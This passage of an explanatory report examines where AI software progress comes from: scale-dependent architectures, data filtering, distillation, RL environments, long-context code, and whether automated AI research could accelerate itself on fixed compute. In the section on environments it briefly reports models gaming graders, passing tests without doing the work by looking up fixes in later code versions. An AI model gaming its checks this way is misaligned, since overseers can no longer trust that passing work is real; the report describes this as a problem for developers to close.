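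They concede that better settings might exist. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and long believed that the SGD optimizer was inherently bad at training transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. The models in these experiments also processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the results are only weak evidence of how well either design uses long contexts.

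A redesigned LSTM can compete with transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared one, called xLSTM, with transformers of the Llama 2 design in 672 training runs. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute at every scale they tested, from about 3 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations. Because it stayed ahead over that whole range, its loss must fall about as steeply with compute as the transformers' does. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

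This result suggests that good scaling comes from a combination of design choices, and that attention is not the only way to get it. It does not show that the older LSTM scales well, because the xLSTM can process tokens in parallel during training and alternates its memory layers with the kind of layers that transformers place between attention steps.

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they ran no ablations on data. Better data can also change the slope of a scaling curve. Their total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they think the gap could come from data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many smaller inventions.

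### How one invention can look like yearly progress

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, each algorithm is a straight line that slopes downward. The horizontal distance between two lines is the efficiency gain of the better algorithm, measured by how much more compute the worse one needs to reach the same loss. If an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, the lines with and without it are parallel. The transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows with compute.

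If companies keep buying more chips, each year's transformer will be a dot further to the right on the transformer line. Even if nobody changes the algorithm, the horizontal distance from the newest dot to the LSTM line will grow every year, so anyone who measures efficiency against LSTMs will record steady algorithmic progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a numerical example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if researchers invented nothing in between, the usual method would show a tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39 percent a year.

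Gundlach and colleagues call this problem reference dependence. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. This is close to what the fitted curves imply, since C^0.39 grows by about 70 percent a year if compute grows fourfold a year. But the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so the rate of progress measured against those is zero.

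An estimate of yearly algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated baseline. Researchers can keep measuring fast progress against an old algorithm while the algorithms in use stay the same.

The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at every scale, which is probably wrong. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained over 300 models and found that the saving grows with compute, reaching more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations for a well-chosen design. As a check, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. This confirms a saving of about sevenfold at one scale, but one comparison is not enough to show that the saving grows.

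*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) estimates an even larger saving, 20-fold at 10^20 operations and more than 40-fold beyond 10^25. In theory, extra experts may mainly change a scaling law's constants or may change its exponents, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the two cases.

If these savings grow with compute, progress measured against dense transformers is above zero but may still be slow. If compute grows fourfold each year, a rise in savings from 20-fold to 40-fold over five tenfold increases in compute works out at about 9 percent a year. Growing savings would also strengthen the main argument, because another of the larger gains of the past decade would depend on scale.

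### Innovations that help small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also concluded that the biggest innovations depend on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute. A compute-dependent innovation helps little or even hurts at low compute but brings large gains at high compute.

The researchers estimated from published results that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times, mixture-of-experts designs 7 to 11 times, and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, about 5 to 7 times. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations had smaller gains, such as 1.7 times each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The transformer estimate comes from machine translation,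 where the first transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French system with 23 times less compute.

They then tested several innovations in models of two sizes, based on OpenAI's GPT-2. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
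| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention routine | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent innovations came close to matching the baseline in the larger model but never produced a gain. This is unsurprising for multi-query attention, whose main benefit is making a trained model faster to run.

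The compute-independent innovations also depended on scale in these results, but they became less useful as the model grew. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the decline continued, improvements that an AI discovered in small models, using little compute, would help little in large ones. But two sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The researchers also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the standard model takes about 600,000, so the larger models may have been at an earlier stage of learning.

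Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains. That share seems to depend on how one combines the gains. If one multiplies the team's published estimates together, these innovations account for 86 to 89 percent of the doublings, close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer and the rebalancing. Josephson concludes that the speed of self-improvement depends on how easily AI systems can find more such innovations.

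### Better algorithms with compute held fixed

An AI that improves its own software on a fixed supply of chips needs algorithms that work better at the same training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of what better algorithms would achieve with compute fixed. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative, an extreme case of scale dependence, replaces A with the smaller of A and T, giving C = min(A, T) × T.

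| A | T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Raising A from 10 to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100 in the usual model but changes nothing in the alternative model, because the better algorithms don't help until there is enough compute to use them. If compute then rises tenfold, capability in the alternative model rises 100-fold. In that case, an AI that had done excellent research on a fixed supply of chips would see almost no benefit until someone built a bigger data center.

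Cunningham and colleagues write that experiments by Gundlach's team show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That is fair for the small scales the team measured but too strong for frontier models. The experiments don't support the more extreme alternative model either, because the transformer was already several times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations.

A scale-dependent invention can also be very valuable at fixed compute. If a laboratory still used LSTMs and could never train with more than 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the extrapolated curves imply that inventing the transformer would immediately make its training 352 times more efficient. With compute fixed, that advantage wouldn't keep growing, so the laboratory would lose one source of past progress. But scale dependence doesn't limit how good the next invention could be at today's scale.

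Such an invention may be hard to find if it looks unpromising in small tests. At 10^13 operations, a transformer would have looked no better than an LSTM. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this, since their final experiments took only three days on eight V100 GPUs, an old type of chip, and still showed that the transformer's scaling curve is steeper. But they already knew which design had won, whereas an AI trying out thousands of new ideas would have to decide which steep curves to trust. Josephson replies to Davidson that experiments called small at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

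### Whether researchers would find other methods

In reply to the argument from scale dependence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past innovations may have favored large scale because researchers had growing amounts of compute and looked for ways to use it. Without the prospect of more compute, researchers have little reason to develop an algorithm that works only in huge training runs, and no way to check that it works. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that make better use of the training runs they could still do. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. Academic laboratories already develop some such methods because they have few chips.

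In its essay, Epoch AI accepts that some innovations could bring large benefits at fixed compute, but doubts that they are easy to find, since nobody has found them yet. Laboratories have a strong reason to look, because any saving lets them train a better model on the same budget. But they can also get a better model by buying more chips, which they could not do if compute were frozen.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial test, because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Sanderson and colleagues note that the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips and performed about as well or worse. Scarcity may well have pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency. But its main savings came partly from a mixture-of-experts design, whose benefits probably depend on scale, and it still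 had millions of GPU-hours available.

Scale dependence also makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress, which could be slower or faster than the record suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible innovations. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rates, which is a reason to expect slow progress if compute is frozen. But the pool available to today's largest training runs is newer and less explored than earlier pools, so it might contain more innovations. Experiments at 10^17 operations can't determine how many are left in it.

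The best evidence that directed research can succeed comes from people who optimize small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs cannot explain this, because the level of performance was fixed and the switch from LSTMs had happened years earlier. The drop in training time overstates the reduction in operations, though, because faster code shortens training without reducing the arithmetic.

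The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to code tuned for the hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they suggest that better algorithms gave a fivefold gain even at small scale, and that better data contributed the most.

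## How much of the gain came from better data

"Better data" can mean three things. A developer can train on more tokens, which is scale. A developer can also select better existing text, by dropping spam and broken pages or changing the mix of sources, which is software progress. Or the developer can make new data by paying experts to write worked solutions, having a model generate text, or building tasks for reinforcement learning. This also counts as software progress, although the finished model's training compute doesn't include the wages and computing used to make the data.

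### Crossing old recipes with new text

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment that varies recipes and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one public training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text corpus. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

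Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Every model had the same tokenizer and context length, and at each budget Patel and Han looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens.

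At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, or 1.51-fold a year, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. Changing both, from the 2019 recipe and corpus to the 2025 pair, gave 1.57-fold a year, well below the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

The gains from better recipes and better data rarely depended on each other. In a grid of all 49 combinations, a model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal. The 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year for six years is only about 15-fold. Data therefore accounts for about 92 percent of the doublings if it is counted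 first, and about 52 percent if recipes are counted first.

Nearly all of this gain must have come from better selection. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. The newer corpora are much larger, but their size would matter only in bigger runs.

Patel and Han are cautious about extending the result to larger runs, because their largest budget is about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they may gain more from careful selection than large ones do, and some of the recipe changes since 2019 were meant for large runs. The recipe figure is also less certain than its error bars suggest, because Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate.

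The choice of test matters too. The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. But OLMES consists of general questions in English, so teaching a model to program does little to raise its score. Finally, most of the corpora are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Developers can improve their data only so much by selecting from a fixed stock of text, and the experiment did not cover synthetic text or expert work, which could add to that stock.

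### Filtering in larger runs

Larger experiments show that selection still helps well beyond 10^19 operations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from standard benchmarks and keeps the closest matches. The researchers trained more than 500 models, using between 10^19 and 10^22 operations for each. Their selection had a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public corpus, and 4.7 over the pool they selected from.

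The method also worked without selecting pages for the test. Models trained on pages chosen for their similarity to 39 other benchmarks matched or beat the baselines on tests that had played no part in the selection. Models trained on text chosen for the standard tests did best on those tests but lost some broader ability.

The best filter became looser as compute grew. The study estimated that a developer should keep the top 3 percent of the text at 10^20 operations and the top 30 percent at 10^23, though the second figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a different kind of quality filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise.

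Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filtering when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the same text many times. The smallest models did badly when trained on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with any filtered version. Even pages with scrambled word order helped a large enough model, perhaps because it could still learn which words occur together.

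If their trend holds, the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10^30 operations. That is hundreds or thousands of times GPT-4.5's training compute, depending on which of the earlier estimates is right, so filtering would remain useful for years even if compute keeps growing quickly. Developers can also get more out of good text by repeating it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered corpus can beat one pass through a corpus ten times as large, if the developer adjusts the training recipe.

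For an AI working with a fixed supply of chips, the evidence on data filtering is more encouraging than the evidence on transformers, because a good filter is useful without more compute, while the transformer's advantage grows only as compute does. Filtering may even help most when developers lack the compute to train on all the available data.

### Data aimed at the tasks people measure

Before anyone had run such an experiment, the researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data, so they should split progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba with nearly the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training data.

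Millidge uses "high-quality data" to mean data that resembles the tasks developers want a model to do or, more cynically, the tests they use. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resembles preparing for an exam. Llama 2 probably contains more information from obscure 2008 forum posts, but developers don't test for that.

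He acknowledges that Qwen3's corpus was also bigger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data quality from that of scale. He calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the question properly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han have now done roughly that for small models and found that the newer data helped more than the newer recipes, as he had bet it would.

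His argument also explains why studies based on loss may miss much of the benefit. Hans Gundlach's team could not account for all of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, and suggested data as one possible source of the rest. Data may have contributed more than that unexplained part, because both studies measure how well models predict general text, whereas drilling a model on mathematics mainly improves its mathematics.

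Epoch AI finds the argument plausible for a different reason. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the differences in their designs seem too small to explain that. Yet some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress, so Epoch AI doubts that data accounts for all of the progress.

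### The compute behind distilled and synthetic data

Some of the apparent gain from data comes from compute that someone else used. The clearest case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, while a teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, or write clean worked answers that are hard to find on the web. The student learns faster because the teacher has already learned the patterns from much more text.

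Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 percent of the compute to train. DistilBERT could not have been trained with so little compute without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the two models together took 103, and the result was slightly worse than BERT. Counting only DistilBERT's 3 units would suggest a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

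A developer that already has a large teacher model can save compute by distilling it into many smaller ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. But the student's low training compute does not reflect a discovery that would also cut the compute needed to train the next frontier model by a factor of 33.

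Synthetic text raises the same accounting problem whenever a stronger model writes it. It can supplement web text in pretraining but, on the evidence of *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), cannot yet replace it. The paper compares web text with text that models had rephrased or written in the style of a textbook. For models with a billion parameters, rephrased text alone was not significantly better than web text, and textbook-style text alone was notably worse. Mixtures did better than synthetic text alone. A model trained on one third textbook-style text overtook one trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds fell behind.

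### Environments as training data

For reinforcement learning, the data consists of tasks and ways to score them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry in early 2026 about how developers make these. An environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In one common type, the instruction is to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests to check that the bug is gone. Successful attempts can also serve as examples for later training, so an environment can produce new data as long as the model keeps learning from its attempts.

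Good tasks are hard to make in bulk. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, comparing its attempts teaches it nothing, so developers want tasks it solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. They also have to close loopholes, because models find ways to pass the grader without doing the work, such as looking up the fix in a later version of the same code. The people interviewed said finding experts was easier than checking their work. One complained that many copies of websites were useless because their builders had carelessly let an AI write them.

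Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 and that training on it uses about $2,400 of compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. For comparison, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

### Whether AI could do the data work

Patel doubts that AI systems can supply their own data fast enough to improve themselves quickly. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. To get a model to that point, companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and explain their reasoning, even for skills as modest as polishing a Word document. He also thinks data explains why weaker developers catch up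 quickly, since they can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy its training code that way.

This stems from a weakness in how models learn. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Making the models bigger would not close the gap. In the Chinchilla scaling law, limited model size and limited data each add a penalty to the loss, and the two penalties are about equal when a developer splits the compute budget well between model size and data. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so the data penalty could roughly double without raising the loss. Because the law's data exponent is about 0.28, that doubling would allow only about a tenfold cut in data. Models would need a better algorithm to learn as efficiently as people do.

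Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the other side in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), a podcast debate with Patel. He distinguishes data that experts write from knowledge about which data to use. He argues that the improvement from OpenWebText to newer corpora came almost entirely from better scraping and filtering, which an automated researcher could study with some GPUs and no experts. Patel and Han accept that this is compatible with their results. If he is right, AI could speed up the kind of work that produced their 12-fold gain from data.

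Greenblatt similarly thinks that environments improved after 2024 mainly because developers learned what to build and used large amounts of AI labor to build it. He also thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a big difference, and points out that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5 percent of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that a small share of spending does not prove that an input is unimportant, but neither of them offered a measurement of what happens when expert data runs short.

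Greenblatt suggested testing this by having two teams design a model's post-training, one using current methods, a strong AI and very few experts, and the other using 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects current methods to do quite well. Nobody has published such a comparison. To show whether an AI can build something better than itself, it would have to use models no stronger than the AI doing the work.

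### Forethought's four bottlenecks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the fullest attempt to settle the argument. It looks for reasons why data would stop AI research from speeding itself up. It concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research, because companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgment. Its main argument concerns what happens once that research is automated.

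One objection is that automating the economy would take millions of recorded examples of every job. The essay answers that AI researchers could first invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Learning algorithms work well across fields, even though a trained network often fails outside its own: AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded their work for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job. This answer depends on an algorithm nobody has invented, and the essay notes that it is unclear how much language models have improved at learning from little data.

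Another objection is that past progress relied on ever more training data. Forethought has a good reply, because software progress means getting the same ability from less, and researchers can reuse one dataset in thousands of experiments. The reply does not cover innovations that need larger training runs. Forethought accepts that these could well block self-sustaining acceleration, but treats them as a compute problem.

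The objection about data quality is harder to dismiss. So far, developers have improved data by finding or copying the work of skilled people. Once an AI is better than those people, it has to construct better examples itself. It could do this by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. According to the essay, this should slow progress without preventing acceleration, because the extra difficulty applies about equally at every step.

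The conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If the lack of human examples makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the penalty compounds, multiplying the time by 1.5 for the first advance, 2.25 for the second and 3.4 for the third, each takes 18 months and progress does not accelerate. With a fixed supply of chips, a growing penalty is quite possible, since longer thinking uses compute that experiments and training also need. In support of the assumption, the essay notes that data in many fields is already close to the level of the best people. If software progress has not slowed in those fields, the penalty may be small.

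The essay's most original objection is the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with transformers because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use them. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, so the next model may be worse at working with the new method than with the old one. A few AI-written papers would not be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn. The AI would have to write a large and varied body of material about each invention, or get better at learning from few examples. Forethought would be surprised if the bottlenecks together more than doubled the length of the process, but this is a judgment, not a model result.

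### Data work with a fixed supply of chips

Selecting text is the most promising kind of data work for an AI to take over. An AI can propose a filter, train small models on the filtered text and measure the improvement without waiting for people. These tests use compute, and the Apple study needed over 500 training runs. They can also mislead, since a filter that works best for small models may be too strict for large ones. Because the stock of text is finite, faster research might use up the remaining gains sooner.

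Generating synthetic text takes less research but more computing. If the model that generates the text is the same size as the model trained on it, generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it once. Generating drafts that the developer discards takes further compute. With a fixed number of chips, synthetic text is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the trained model at least as much as using the same compute for more training would.

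Building environments is mostly programming and checking, so AI labor could greatly expand the supply. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt thought that AI systems would still struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves and that their help would increase gradually. He also expected methods for creating data to carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic improvements, which would weaken any compounding. The prices from early 2026 suggest a further limit. If a task costs $200 to $2,000 to make and $2,400 to train on, making it for free would cut the total cost by only 8 to 45 percent. There is more to gain from making tasks from which models learn more per dollar of compute. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, but does not know how far this could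 go.

AI can do least to speed up the collection of data that only people or the physical world can supply. However fast an AI does research, it must wait a year to observe a year of factory faults, and it cannot make a company hand over its private records. AI research depends less on such data than most work does, because its tasks, failures and results all occur inside the company doing the research. An AI could therefore get much better at improving AI while still lacking the data to do many other jobs.

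## Code that makes larger models and longer contexts possible

Better data and better learning algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Other software lets developers use more compute than they otherwise could. A laboratory with 16,000 GPUs can train one model on all of them only if its code can divide up the work, and a model can take in a long document only if the document's data fits in the chips' memory. Accounts of past progress usually count bigger training runs and longer contexts as scale, even though both depended on new code.

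### Why long contexts are expensive

In a transformer, the attention step computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with each earlier token's key to decide how much weight to give that earlier token, then adds up the values multiplied by these weights. Many "heads" do this in parallel in every layer. If a text doubles in length, it has twice as many tokens, and each is compared with twice as many earlier tokens on average, so attention takes four times as many operations.

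Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token in each layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each pair of tokens, attention compares the two and adds in the value, which takes about 4 × 16,384 operations per layer. A text of T tokens has about T²/2 pairs, so attention takes about 4.1 million × T² operations in total. The rest of the network takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 810 billion × T. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used in the main stages of pretraining, attention adds only 4 percent to this. The two parts take equal numbers of operations at about 196,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention takes five times as many as everything else. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that the model read a million tokens in 77 seconds on 128 H100 GPUs.

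Memory runs short sooner. While a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. Each of Llama's heads works with 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. If every head had its own keys and values, one token would need

2 × 126 layers × 128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 8.3 megabytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A text of 131,072 tokens would need 1.08 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one conversation would fill 14 GPUs before the developer had loaded the model itself.

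### Storing less and moving less

Llama avoids this by sharing keys and values between heads. In multi-query attention, a 2019 method, all heads share one set. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a set, and it has eight sets for its 128 heads. DeepSeek's latent attention instead compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, using a compression that the model learns during training.

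| Design | Stored per token | Stored for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, if every head had its own set | 8,258 KB | 1,082 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B as built, with 8 sets | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, if all heads shared one set | 65 KB | 8.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, with latent attention | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the two models as built. Latent attention accounts for only part of the sevenfold difference between them, because DeepSeek-V3 also has fewer layers (61). Per layer, DeepSeek-V3 stores 1,152 bytes for each token and Llama stores 4,096, a 3.6-fold difference. The best choice also depends on the hardware. According to calculations in *GQLA* (2026), when eight GPUs share the work, each needs its own copy of the compressed list, so a grouped layout that is larger in total can take up less memory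 on each GPU.

Sharing lowers quality. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), multi-query and grouped-query attention perform worse than the original design, while latent attention performs better. With all three, the number of operations still grows with the square of the context length, a limit that Singh (2026) notes for grouped-query attention in *Not All Attention Is Equal*.

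FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reorganizes the arithmetic of attention without changing the model. A GPU has a large, relatively slow memory and a small, fast one. The standard routine writes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens to the slow memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory. The attention weights must add up to 1, which seems to require the whole table at once. FlashAttention avoids this by keeping a running maximum and total, and rescaling its partial result after each block. The answer is mathematically the same, and the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

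In a test on GPT-2, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It performed 13 percent more operations, because it recomputes some results instead of storing them, so it would count as a small step backward if progress were measured in operations. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 with a context of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while the fastest earlier code needed 4.7 days with a context of 1,024 tokens.

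*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reduces the training a model needs to use a long context. Many models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, with a different speed for each pair. The slowest pairs never complete a full turn within the training length, so a longer text rotates them to angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows these pairs to keep them within the trained range. It leaves the fast pairs alone, since the model needs them to tell nearby tokens apart, and partly slows the pairs in between.

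With this change, YaRN extended Llama 2's context 32-fold to 128,000 tokens in 600 training steps, using roughly 0.1 percent as much text as the model's pretraining. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its model's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 steps, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Developers can therefore do most of their pretraining on short passages, where attention takes little compute.

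### What longer contexts contributed

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 50. The advertised length can greatly overstate how much text a model handles accurately. Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepts 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI estimates from two reading and retrieval tests that its accuracy drops below 80 percent at about 460 tokens. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a window of 1 million tokens, the same estimate was about 880,000 in June 2025. Usable length probably grew faster than the windows did, but the data cover less than a year.

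Growth in context windows seems to have slowed since. The programmer Simon Willison records that Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens in 2025. In March 2026, two newer Claude models still had 1-million-token windows, though Anthropic no longer charged extra for long prompts.

Nobody has measured how much of the overall capability gain came from longer contexts. The benefit for predicting ordinary text shrinks quickly as contexts grow. In the GPT-2 experiment, perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.6 when the context doubled to 2,048 tokens, and only to 17.5 when it doubled again. Some other tasks require a long context. In a test called Path-X, a model reads an image one pixel at a time, 16,384 in all, and decides whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers ran out of memory or did no better than guessing, while one with FlashAttention got 61.4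 percent right.

The main studies of software progress would miss most of this. The models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* read only short passages, and the period it covers ends in 2023, before most of the growth in context length. Longer contexts also made other advances possible. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that reinforcement learning on long tasks needs contexts that can hold long attempts, so the code that made those contexts possible deserves some of the credit for the resulting gains. It also estimates that a million tokens can hold only about half an hour of computer use recorded as screenshots, which suggests that context still limits what agents can learn on the job.

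### Larger models and larger clusters

Mixture-of-experts designs add parameters without adding much compute. The network contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this tenfold difference explains most of the 11-fold gap in GPU-hours that Sanderson and colleagues cite.

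The unused experts still take up memory, and tokens have to travel between the GPUs that hold the experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network connecting their GPUs limits DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second for one user, however fast the chips are. A much faster network would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

Very deep networks can also fail to train at all. If each of 126 layers amplified its signal by 10 percent, the signal would grow about 160,000-fold. Normalization prevents this by rescaling the signals at each layer. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of such fixes. A small model may train well enough without them, so an ablation at that scale would show little benefit. A large run that breaks down never reaches the target loss, however much compute it uses.

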